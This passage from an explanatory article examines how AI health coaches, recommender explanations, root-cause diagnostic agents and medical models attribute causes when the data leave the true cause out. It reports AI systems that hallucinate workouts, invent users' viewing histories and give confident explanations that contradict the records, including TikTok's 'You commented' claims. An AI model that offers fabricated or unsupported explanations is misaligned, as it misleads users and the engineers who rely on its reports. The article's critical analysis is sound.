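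Misreading the watch changes could have affected the grade, but it doesn't explain why the grade varied when the columnist repeated the question with the same history. ChatGPT sometimes failed to retain his age and gender or to use his recent blood tests. It also relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the maximum amount of oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are 13 percent too low on average. A user who asked only once would not have seen how much the grade varied.

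OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings and that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently in each conversation. It said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic's Claude gave the columnist a C, then grades between C and B− when he repeated the question. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary and Claude can provide only general context for health data. Both companies said their products don't replace doctors or provide diagnoses. Apple said it had not worked directly with either company on these products, had validated its fitness measures, and keeps improving its heart-rate measurements.

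One person's experience can't show how often such errors occur. The columnist did find ChatGPT useful for narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. Answering that from his records doesn't require knowing why his activity changed.

### How people have received Google's coach

Google began a public preview of its Gemini-based coach in October 2025. In *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here*, Google warned of "some gaps". In May 2026 the company replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes the coach. On its product page, Google promises to help users "connect the dots" in their data.

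*How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes how the coach handles the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" It checks that there is enough recent data, chooses measures, contrasts the relevant days, and compares the results with the user's normal levels and with population statistics. This is a reasonable way to answer the question as worded, but people tend to exercise when they have time and feel well, and they may sleep better on those days anyway. Comparing the user with their own average or with other people doesn't rule that out, so the coach would need more evidence before telling them that exercise improves their sleep.

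According to Google's help page, the coach also uses information that users log by hand or share in conversation. This could add stress to the data, but if someone mentions stress only after a bad night, the data would make it look as though stress always ruins their sleep.

Patel and Thng report that Google has evaluated the coach for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, using more than a million human annotations. Raters could penalize an unsupported cause under "accuracy", but they would usually have no way to know what had kept a user awake.

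Reviews of the coach have been mixed. Bhatia (*I've used Google Health for 2 months*, 2026) found the app much improved by August but complained that its AI remembered too much. A Tom's Guide writer (*Google Health gets a lot of hate*) came to prefer the app to Apple Health and ChatGPT Health. Stinson (*Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, 2026) reported at the end of November that some users were still dissatisfied after an October update, and that reviewers had found the coach's advice unreliable and sometimes contradictory.

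The most serious complaints are about hallucinations and misread data. In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collected reports of made-up workouts and of the app mistaking laundry folding for swimming. When one user took their tracker off for a couple of hours, the app treated that time as sleep. Google had not answered TechRadar's questions when the article appeared.

Complaints about false causes are much less prominent in this coverage, but that is weak evidence that the coach gets causes right. Users know whether they went for a run, but they usually can't tell whether coffee, stress or a warm room kept them awake. Lee and Calvo argue that sensor data create an "illusion of objectivity", which makes statements such as "you are stressed" seem as authoritative as measurements. If so, users would be especially unlikely to question a coach that cites their heart rate as evidence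 of stress.

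## Recommender systems and the unrecorded reasons for a choice

A recommender system chooses which products, films or videos to show each person. It usually logs what it showed and what the person clicked, watched or bought, but not why. A shopper may have been buying a gift, following a friend's advice or in an unusual mood, or someone else may have been using a shared account. When the system explains a recommendation with "because you like X", it has inferred that reason from the choices alone.

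### How a gift becomes a taste

Suppose a shopper buys a fishing rod for their father's birthday. A false explanation can then arise as follows:

1. The store logs the purchase, but not that the rod was a gift.
2. People who buy rods often buy more tackle, so the recommender raises its estimate of how likely this shopper is to want some.
3. On the shopper's next visit, it ranks a fishing reel near the top.
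4. A language model receives the reel and the purchase history and writes, "We chose this reel because you like fishing."

The ranking is reasonable, since most people who buy a fishing rod do fish. The explanation "Because you bought a fishing rod" would have been true. The mistake is in the last step, where the system makes a claim about the shopper's taste based only on a purchase.

Recording the reason doesn't help if a later step discards it. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) built reference explanations from Amazon reviews by extracting each opinion about the product. In their example, a review begins by calling a sweater a gift for the reviewer's sister. The reference explanation leaves out the sister and gives the cute design as a reason the user would appreciate it. A model trained to imitate such references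 would learn to explain gifts by the buyer's own taste.

### When the unrecorded factor also affects what people see

The gift led to a false claim about one shopper, but an unmeasured confounder can bias estimates for everyone. A confounder here is a factor that affects both which items people see and how they respond. *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives income as an example. People's past purchases reflect their income, so a recommender trained on those purchases shows different items to richer and poorer people. Income also affects what they buy. A system that ignores income may put too much weight on price and recommend too many cheap items.

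People also find many items for themselves. Suppose half of a store's shoppers are on tight budgets, which the store doesn't record. If everyone saw a cheap pair of headphones, 10 percent of the budget shoppers and 2 percent of the others would buy them, or 6 percent overall. But budget shoppers look for bargains, so 80 percent of them see the headphones, compared with 20 percent of the others. Of every 1,000 shoppers, 500 see the headphones and 42 of those buy them. The store would estimate that 8.4 percent of all its shoppers would buy the headphones if they saw them. That estimate is too high because of omitted-variable bias, since the store attributes an effect of the shoppers' budgets to the product.

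*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) treats a film's director as a confounder of this kind, since the director's fans are more likely both to watch the film and to rate it highly. Its method uses both people's film choices and their ratings. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives an example in which this approach cannot determine what a user prefers. It argues that, in general, estimating preferences without bias requires extra information about the unmeasured confounders, and it proposes using a proxy for them. For gifts, a store might use gift wrapping or delivery to a different address as the proxy.

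### Confounding in fully recorded data

A company can create confounding even if it records everything its recommender uses. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the advertising company Criteo, shows that this happens when a model omits a feature (any recorded fact about the user or the visit) that influenced earlier recommendations.

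Suppose a store records whether each visitor arrived through its gift guide, as half of them do. It can show a visitor either a fishing reel or a gift box, with these click rates:

| Visitors | Reel | Gift box |
|---|---|---|
| From the gift guide | 9% | 10% |
| Others | 4% | 1% |
| Average | 6.5% | 5.5% |

If the store had to show everyone the same item, it should choose the reel. Each day, the store trains a model on the previous day's log. It shows the item the model recommends 95 percent of the time and the other item 5 percent of the time, to keep learning about both.

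| Day | Model uses the gift guide? | Preferred item | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model yet | None (random choice) | 6.00% |
| 1 | No | Reel | 6.45% |
| 2 | Yes | Gift box for gift-guide visitors, reel for others | 6.90% |
| 3 | No | Gift box | 5.55% |
| 4 and 5 | No | Reel | 6.45% |

After Day 2, the engineers decide the extra feature isn't worth keeping and return to the method they used for Day 1. In the Day 2 log, 95 percent of the people who saw the gift box had come from the gift guide, and those visitors click a lot on either item. The log therefore shows a click rate of 9.55 percent for the gift box and 4.25 percent for the reel. The new model picks the gift box for everyone and does worse than random choice on Day 3. The problem disappears on Day 4, because the gift guide had no influence on what people saw on Day 3.

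This is a small version of a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, who used two features with five values each, ten possible items and 400,000 samples. The click rate in their simulation also fell on Day 3 and then recovered.

In an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a system, the problem can last as long as the test. Suppose one version uses the gift guide, the other doesn't, and both train on their combined log. With the numbers above, the version without the guide keeps choosing the gift box. The guide then seems to raise the click rate by 1.35 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 0.45. Merkov and colleagues recommend training each version only on its own log, although this gives each one less data.

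Modular design can have the same effect. One team might predict clicks while another predicts which clicks lead to sales, and the system multiplies the two predictions. If the teams use different features, each model lacks a feature that influenced the recommendations in its training data. Giving both models the same features avoids this, but the sales model has far fewer examples to learn from and may become less accurate.

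The mechanism is sound, but how often it does damage is unknown. In an appendix, Merkov and colleagues call it "reasonable speculation" that most technology companies do nothing to prevent the problem, because no paper describes doing so. They also assume that a company knows everything that determined what people saw. That can hold for the system's own recommendations, because income can influence those only through recorded behaviour such as past purchases, but it doesn't hold for the headphones, which budget shoppers found for themselves.

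### Training for the worst case

A common correction for uneven exposure gives more weight to responses from users who were unlikely to see the item. If a user had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing an item, their response counts ten times. This chance is called the propensity, and the store has to estimate it from measured features. In the headphones example, the store knows only that half of all shoppers see the product, so every response gets a weight of 2 and the estimate remains 8.4 percent. With the true propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights would be 1.25 and 5, and the store would get the correct 6 percent.

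The Robust Deconfounder, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, assumes a limit on how far the unmeasured factor can shift the propensity. Let p be the propensity given the measured features and p̃ the true one, which also depends on the unmeasured factor. The assumption is that

1/Γ ≤ [p̃/(1 − p̃)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ

so the factor can multiply or divide the odds of exposure by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. The correct weight, 1/p̃, must then satisfy

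1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ ≤ 1/p̃ ≤ 1 + (1/p − 1)Γ

For the headphones, p is 0.5 and the true odds are either four times or one quarter of the estimated odds. Setting Γ to 4 gives a range of 1.25 to 5, whose endpoints are the two correct weights.

Training alternates between finding the weights within the range that make the model's total error largest and adjusting the model to reduce that error. If the correct weights lie within the range, the model's true average error is at most this worst-case error, apart from chance variation in the sample.

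This limits the damage from confounding but doesn't recover people's true preferences. Errors are never negative, so the worst case in the basic method is the largest allowed weight for every example. All the weights for the headphones rise from 2 to 5, and the estimate stays at 8.4 percent. The method changes the result only when propensities differ. With Γ at 4, the weight of an item with a propensity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 5, while the weight of an item with a propensity of 0.1 rises from 10 to 37, so the rarely seen item counts for relatively more. A second version measures the error relative to an existing model, and Ding and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a correct bound, it will do no worse than that model.

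The guarantee depends on Γ, which the developer must choose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation*, object that the approach is valid only when the true propensity is close enough to the estimated one. Li (2026), in *PUID*, objects to using the same Γ for every user. A new user with an almost empty profile may need a wider bound than a user whose profile is complete, so a single Γ may make the bound too narrow for the first or needlessly wide for the second.

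*PUID* therefore sets a separate bound for each user-item pair. The table shows the chance, averaged over users, that a model ranks an item the user liked above one they disliked. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary weighting | One bound | Bound for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat (shopping) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Yahoo!R3 (music) | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.766 |

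The improvements over a single bound are less than one percentage point and inconsistent. When Li removed half of the training interactions, the single bound did better on Coat (0.633 against 0.621) and on Yahoo!R3 (0.606 against 0.599).

*PUID* also sets its bounds in a doubtful way, by assuming that measured and unmeasured features provide proportional amounts of information about exposure. Li tested this by hiding some features and checking that both the hidden and the remaining ones reduced uncertainty, but extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so almost any features would have passed. The formula also appears to be backwards, because it widens the bound when measured features predict exposure well, which is when the paper argues the bound should be narrower. Even a complete shopper profile could lack any sign that the shopper was buying for their father.

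### Why the system chose an item and why the user will like it

Suppose the store removed all confounding and correctly predicted that 30 percent of people with this shopper's history would click on the reel. That would justify saying "people who bought this rod often look at this reel", which explains why the system chose the item. But it wouldn't show that this shopper likes fishing, which is a possible reason for wanting the reel.

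Many explanation generators learn from product reviews and so mix users' opinions with the system's reasoning. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviews don't contain that reasoning. Its system uses needs and features mentioned in earlier reviews to predict whether someone will like an item. It then uses SHAP to find which of these mattered most to the prediction, and a language model puts them into words.

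Explanations grounded in the system's reasoning often did not match the user's own reasons. On hotel reviews, FIRE's explanations matched the need in the guest's review 56 percent of the time and the hotel feature 24 percent of the time. The six other models matched the need 30 to 46 percent of the time and the feature 14 to 22 percent. One guest had enjoyed taking the boat into town, while FIRE's explanation cited easy access to amenities and varied food. A brief review won't list everything a guest liked, so some of the explanations that didn't match may also have been true.

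An explanation can also describe an item accurately but misstate the person's tastes. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, measured factual errors and mismatches with taste separately. In explanations of book recommendations by a system called G-Refer, 11.2 percent of the features were wrong about the book, and 45.5 percent didn't fit the reader's apparent tastes. Wang's method reduced these figures to 9.8 and 16.8 percent.

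Wang inferred users' apparent tastes from features they had praised in past reviews. If the shopper had praised the fishing rod, "because you like fishing" would pass the test even if the rod was a gift. Human judges agreed with the measure in 75 to 84 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset, but they saw only a summary of the same reviews, so they would usually have missed a gift too.

### Whether untrue explanations are caught

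Some explanations contradict the company's own data. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated TikTok accounts and compared the app's explanations with what the accounts had done. One account that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of its recommended videos, an error that unmeasured causes cannot explain. TikTok may have changed since, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that the results of one-off audits often hold only briefly.

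Fluent wording can hide such errors from standard tests. Kabongo and Guigue compared explanations from six models with the opinions in users' reviews of Amazon products. The explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. But when a language model checked each statement in the explanations, it found that the reviews supported only 4 to 33 percent of the statements, depending on the model and type of product. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, since the reviewer may not have mentioned the point, but the gap shows that similarity scores are a poor test of whether an explanation is true.

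People may not catch the errors either. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 participants rated explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as persuasiveness and transparency. A language model wrote some of the explanations with no information about the user's history or how the system worked, and it made up viewing histories and favourite genres. Those explanations received the highest average rating, 3.63. Explanations based only on the actual path by which the system had reached the film received the lowest, 3.12.

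That gap overstates the appeal of invented histories, because the truthful explanations averaged only one sentence and participants tended to prefer longer texts. Explanations generated from nearly the same prompt, with the user's real viewing history added, are a fairer comparison. They scored 3.57, so the invented histories were about as convincing as real ones. However, participants were judging recommendations meant for other people, and Wardatzky and colleagues note that users might spot errors more easily in explanations of their own recommendations.

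A user who spots the error can't always correct it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, tested how well TikTok accounts could get rid of an unwanted topic. The most effective signal was marking videos "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the app. Once the accounts stopped signalling their lack of interest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

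## Diagnostic systems whose data leave out the fault

When software fails, engineers often find the fault afterwards, so researchers can compare a diagnostic system's answer with the actual cause. They usually can't do this for a shopper's reason for buying something or the cause of one bad night's sleep, because those stay unknown.

### How a monitored neighbour gets the blame

Large online services consist of many small programs, or microservices, that call one another to handle each request. A fault in one of them can slow or break the others, so the service with the most obvious symptoms may be several calls away from the faulty one. Engineers call the search for the source root-cause analysis. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists three main kinds of data that engineers use for it. Metrics are measurements over time, such as response times. Logs are messages that programs write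 as they run, and traces record each request's path from service to service.

*Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional way to find the faulty component. An algorithm builds a graph of which components depend on which, scores each component by its anomalies and its place in the graph, and names the one with the highest score. Like the sleep coach without a catch-all, the algorithm always picks a cause from its list, here the components in the graph.

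Suppose an online shop's front page calls a checkout service, which calls a payment service, which calls a card processor run by another company. The shop has no data from the processor. The processor starts taking two seconds longer on every payment, and each service that waits for it slows down by the same amount. A simple score for each service is the number of standard deviations by which its response time exceeds its usual average.

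| Service | Usual average (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | During the failure (ms) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front page | 300 | 50 | 2,300 | 40 |
| Checkout | 200 | 40 | 2,200 | 50 |
| Payment | 100 | 20 | 2,100 | 100 |
| Card processor | 50 | 10 | 2,050 | 200, if the shop had the data |

The algorithm selects the payment service as the cause. An engineer who followed the slow calls down from the front page would reach the same conclusion, because payment is the last slow service in the shop's data. Their agreement adds little support, since both rely on data that leave out the processor. The payment service is a proxy for the processor, and restarting the service would not fix the slowdown.

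The ranking is still useful because the fault is only one call beyond the top suspect. The conclusion "the fault is in payment or in something it calls" would have been true and would have shown the engineer where to look next.

Sometimes data from a neighbouring component can identify the faulty one. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which a shopping-cart service logged that the inventory service had refused its connection. The message appeared 43 times in the period before the failure and 609 times during it. A language model that received this log correctly identified the inventory service as the faulty component. Some other diagnostic agents follow fixed procedures and would miss the message if those procedures had no step for reading logs.

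### A method built for blind spots

Many methods can only diagnose services that appear in traces, which engineers often have to add to each program by hand. Pham and colleagues call a service without traces a blind spot. In Train Ticket, a booking system that researchers use for testing, 37 of the 64 services are blind spots. TORAI, the method they propose, does without a graph of calls and uses whatever data each service has:

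1. It turns metrics, logs and traces into time series and measures how far each one departs from normal during the failure.
2. It gives each service three severity scores, one for each kind of data. If a kind is missing, its score is zero.
3. It groups services with similar scores and ranks the groups by severity.
4. Within each group, it uses a causal discovery algorithm to look for changes that no other series in the group explains.
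5. It joins the rankings, with the most severe group first, and then picks out the metrics or log messages that changed most in each suspect.

The researchers injected 270 faults into three test systems. TORAI ranked the faulty service first in 77 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the system, and among the top three in 92 to 96 percent. It also placed the cause among the top three in all ten real incidents they tested.

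These blind spots were only partial, because the services without traces still had metrics or logs. The card processor has neither. If the shop added it to the list of services, TORAI would give it zero for all three kinds of data, the same scores as a perfectly healthy service. Pham and colleagues say that when the faulty component shows no strong anomaly, TORAI ranks the affected services at the top. They argue that engineers can trace the fault back from there, which is reasonable if the engineers know that the top-ranked service may be affected by the fault without being its source.

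TORAI also did less well in an independent comparison by Bi and colleagues, who ran it on 90 failures from eight public datasets. The best method that did not use a language model ranked a true cause first for only 39 percent of them. Those failures included faults in individual machines and in single copies of a service, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

A method can allow for hidden causes without being able to identify them. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee et al., 2026) shows that when a common cause is hidden, the same data can fit either a fault in one component or separate faults in two. The paper's method handles such cases better than competing methods, but it outputs only sets of measured variables. It could identify which measured parts of the shop had changed their behaviour, but not that the processor was at fault.

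### What limits language-model agents

Language-model agents can query these data and revise their diagnoses as they go. OpenRCA, a widely used test of this ability, contains 335 failures from a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace. An agent receives half an hour of data and has to report some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the time. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model solved 11.3 percent of the cases when the test first appeared.

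Missing data do not seem to be the main reason for such low scores. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, examined 70 of the marketplace cases. The faulty component had abnormal metrics in 69 of them, but their agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved only 12. They then had a model analyze these cases with access to the correct answers, and used its analysis to extract rules for distinguishing between faults. The rules raised the score on a separate deployment of the marketplace from 11 to 28 out of 78.

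The data singled out the faulty component in at most those 69 cases. A faulty component can have abnormal metrics while five healthy ones look equally abnormal. The payment service also looked abnormal, and a model that already had the answer could easily construct a chain of evidence for it.

The agent in this study was instructed to favour the component whose anomaly began first. Deleting that instruction raised its score from 11 to 19 out of 78. Gopal and Krishnan suggest, but did not test, that the first readings in a data window were often still abnormal because of the previous fault. If so, the agent was blaming components for the effects of an earlier fault that was outside its data.

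Wang and colleagues also concluded that agents have more trouble judging evidence than finding it. They had ordinary code extract the anomalies and left only the final judgement to the language model, which solved 41 to 44 percent of OpenRCA cases. Because a faulty machine's own metrics may look normal, the code also adds a machine to the list of suspects when several programs running on it slow down together. This works because the system has a map of which programs run on which machines. A shop could do the same with its card processor if it listed the processor as something that payment depends on.

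### Reasoning failures that recur

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models and identified 16 recurring reasoning failures. These include blaming the component where a symptom appears instead of the symptom's source, settling on one hypothesis too soon, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts. The best model included the correct component and type of fault among its top three answers in 36 percent of cases on one system and 9 percent on a harder one.

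The researchers also withheld each kind of data in turn. Without metrics, the models' accuracy at locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. The models were still told to give a ranked list of causes, so losing evidence led to more wrong answers rather than fewer answers. Withholding traces often improved the results, apparently because with traces the models had focused on calls between services and neglected other connections.

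Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 investigations by nine agent systems and traced the wrong diagnoses to agents omitting evidence, misreading it or drawing conclusions it did not support. In one investigation, the agent reached the faulty service but did not look at its metrics, then went back and blamed the service showing the symptom. This is the same error as blaming payment, except that the agent could have avoided it with data available to it. Adding checks aimed at these failures raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points, depending on the agent, model and test.

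Better instructions may not be enough to fix diagnostic agents' failures. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* that rewording prompts did not resolve the most common failures. Improving how agents passed information to one another reduced communication failures by up to 15 points.

Agents can also retrieve less evidence when the missing data are not needed. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests how agents investigate cyberattacks when some data sources are removed. One comparison includes only attacker actions whose supporting evidence remained complete after the removal. MiniMax-M3 retrieved enough evidence for 62.5 percent of these actions when it had all the sources, but for only 40.6 percent after the removal. In one case, an agent queried a source that was no longer available and never found the evidence that remained elsewhere.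 However, all five GPT models retrieved more evidence with fewer sources.

### Benchmarks in which the answer is always there

These software benchmarks give no credit for answering "the cause is not in the data". OpenRCA accepts only components and reasons from a fixed list, and Bi and colleagues score a case without an answer as zero, so the best strategy for a high score is always to guess.

Bi and colleagues also removed cases that could have tested this ability. They screened 542 failures and excluded those in which the faulty component was missing from the data or left no detectable evidence. They excluded 56 cases, about one in ten, for lack of evidence. This is sensible for comparing methods, because nobody can diagnose such a case except by luck, but the resulting scores apply only to failures that the data can explain.

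Language models did well on the remaining cases. With three mid-priced models, simple set-ups that let the model choose what to examine ranked a true cause first in 65 to 77 percent of cases. Agents that followed more elaborate, prescribed procedures did so in 16 to 53 percent. If an agent were right 77 percent of the time on failures like these, but a tenth of all failures left no evidence, its overall accuracy would be about 69 percent. The more serious problem is that its answers for the failures without evidence would look the same as its other answers.

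### Systems that can decline to name a cause

Some companies' own diagnostic systems can do what the benchmarks do not reward. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses network failures in Microsoft's Azure data centres. An earlier system added up scores and identified the device with the highest total as the cause. At any time, 0.3 to 1 percent of the links in such a network show some fault, so a network with 10,000 links always has 30 to 100 possible causes. The earlier system identified a cause in the network even when the network was not at fault, and 18 to 22 percent of its attributions were wrong.

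If a signal that CoreSec treats as essential is missing or out of date, the part of the system that relies on it abstains. If no part has enough evidence after 16 minutes, CoreSec names no cause and sends engineers a list of the missing data and the devices that showed partial signs of trouble. Missing data account for about 60 percent of these abstentions and conflicting signals for most of the rest.

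Gaikwad and Pandey report that false attributions fell below 1 percent, while abstentions fell from 10 to 1.5 percent of incidents as the company added data sources. They judged attributions against engineers' later reports, and they acknowledge that the engineers could see CoreSec's answer while writing them. That probably makes CoreSec look better than it is, but they also report an 80 percent drop in repairs triggered by mistake, a measure that does not depend on the engineers' reports. An abstention rule like this can't catch every missing cause, because an unrelated network fault could supply all the essential signals while the real problem lay in the customer's own software.

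Diviner, a language-model system at Meta, distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diviner* that an empty result counts as evidence only if the query covered the right target and period, and that a query that timed out doesn't count. If Diviner can't determine the cause, it reports what it has ruled out or which test to run next.

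Diviner identified the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60 percent, so a partial answer, such as "payment or something it calls", can be valuable. Both figures exclude incidents that engineers could not reliably explain afterwards, which probably include many whose cause was never recorded.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known medical example in which the missing variable was the treatment. In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

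Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. The models' data did not include that care, so the models treated asthma itself as lowering the risk of death.

Suppose, in a hypothetical hospital, that pneumonia kills 15 percent of patients with asthma and 10 percent of others without intensive care, and that intensive care lowers the rate for patients with asthma to 5 percent. If every patient with asthma receives it, the records show death rates of 5 percent for patients with asthma and 10 percent for others. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that patients with asthma are less likely to die under the current policy. If the hospital then used the predictions to send patients with asthma home, their death rate would rise from 5 to 15 percent.

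In that hospital, having asthma did improve a patient's chances of survival, but only because doctors responded to it with intensive care. The care is not a confounder here, because it was a consequence of asthma rather than a cause. Recording the care would have revealed this causal path, but not how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, because the data contained almost no such patients.

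The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had presumably learned the same pattern, but in a form that people could not read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it contained. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable type of model to the data, asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received faster or more intensive care.

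### Diagnosis from an incomplete history

Unlike the pneumonia models, a language model that diagnoses a patient can ask for a missing fact. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by converting 2,000 written cases into conversations, with another language model playing the patient. GPT-4 named the correct condition in 49 percent of cases when it read the full case summary, but in only 26 percent when it had to obtain the facts by asking.

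GPT-4 obtained the complete relevant history in 71 percent of the conversations and committed to a diagnosis without it in the rest. Incomplete histories can't explain the whole decline. Even if all of them had led to wrong diagnoses, 49 percent accuracy on the other conversations would have given about 35 percent overall. The model apparently also had trouble combining facts that arrived over several turns.

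Newer models have replaced GPT-4, and one of them did much better in a test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise in which the model started with a short description and had to request each further finding or test. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 79 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 20 percent for practising doctors, who worked without colleagues or reference material.

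This shows that a strong model can ask for what it needs when the exercise is built around asking. It is weaker evidence of how a model behaves when nobody can supply a fact, because the program running the exercise made up a plausible result if a model requested one that the published case did not contain. A real patient may have forgotten the fact, or the clinic may not offer the test.

Patients also leave out information on their own. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and had some of them consult a language model. Given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the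 relevant information, so a model that answered it immediately would be diagnosing from an incomplete description.

### How soon a wrong attribution comes to light

In software, engineers can often test a diagnosis within minutes by trying the repair. If they restart the payment service and the two-second delay remains, they know to look elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues note that when undoing a change fails to restore service, the change is less likely to be the only cause. The on-call engineers who use CoreSec estimate that a confident wrong answer takes them about 20 minutes to disprove.

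If the card processor happens to recover during the restart, the engineers will probably record payment as the cause, and that false record can affect later diagnoses. Early versions of CoreSec used health summaries from other systems, and some of those summaries were based on CoreSec's own past attributions. A device it had once identified as the cause therefore looked more suspicious the next time, and Gaikwad and Pandey report that this hid unrelated failures for hours. Ghosh and colleagues report that some incidents are never assigned a definitive cause.

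Doctors seldom find out so quickly whether a diagnosis was right. They can't test it with a restart, and many illnesses pass whatever the diagnosis, so a recovery can seem to confirm a wrong one. A patient who gets worse may go to another doctor, and the first may never hear about it.

The asthma error was found before it harmed anyone because it appeared in one model as a rule that doctors could recognize as wrong. If a hospital had relied on the neural network instead, no single death would have revealed the mistake, since some patients with pneumonia die under any policy. With the invented figures above, the hospital would have needed to compare about 140 patients with asthma sent home with 140 treated as before to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in death rates. By then, about 14 more of the patients sent home would have died than if they had received intensive care.

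## Measuring whether confidence in an explanation is deserved

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the explanations are right. An AI sleep coach is calibrated at 80 percent confidence if 80 percent of the explanations it gives with that confidence name the true cause. A single night can't show whether the coach is calibrated. If it was 80 percent sure that coffee caused a bad night's sleep and the cause was a car alarm, that night may be among the 20 percent it would be expected to get wrong.

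Suppose someone knew the main cause of 100 bad nights and compared it with what the coach had said:

| Stated confidence | Explanations | Named the true cause | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 0.20 | 0.298 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of explanations in each group:

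ECE = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.20

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct explanation and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong explanation given with 90 percent confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a correct one adds 0.01. This coach scores 0.298, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 percent every time.

Confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the coach gave every explanation 54 percent confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which explanations to believe. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct explanation came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and the coach in the table gets 0.55 if ties count as half. All these measures need many scored cases, because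 with only 20 explanations in a group, chance can easily move the observed accuracy by 20 percentage points.

### Calibrated forecasts with uncalibrated reasons

A coach's developers can check its forecasts every morning, but good results are not evidence that its explanations are correct. For example, the user who drinks a lot of coffee mainly on days with a deadline has bad nights after 54 percent of heavy-coffee days and 26 percent of other days. A coach that forecasts exactly those chances is perfectly calibrated, whether or not it correctly explains the bad nights.

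Without the heavy coffee, 44 percent of the same days would still have ended in a bad night. If coffee never improves a night, it caused 10 of every 54 bad nights that followed heavy coffee, or 19 percent. A coach that blamed coffee for each of those nights with 80 percent confidence would be right 19 percent of the time.

If coffee were instead harmless and deadlines accounted for the whole 28-point difference, the coach's explanations would never be right. If coffee accounted for the whole difference, the explanations would be right 52 percent of the time. The log, the forecasts and their calibration are the same in all three cases.

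### Where to find true causes for scoring

To score explanations, researchers need cases where they know the cause, and the simplest way to create them is to simulate data. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote equations for 15 kinds of statistical trap and generated five datasets for each. The equations contain the true effects, so the right answers are not in dispute.

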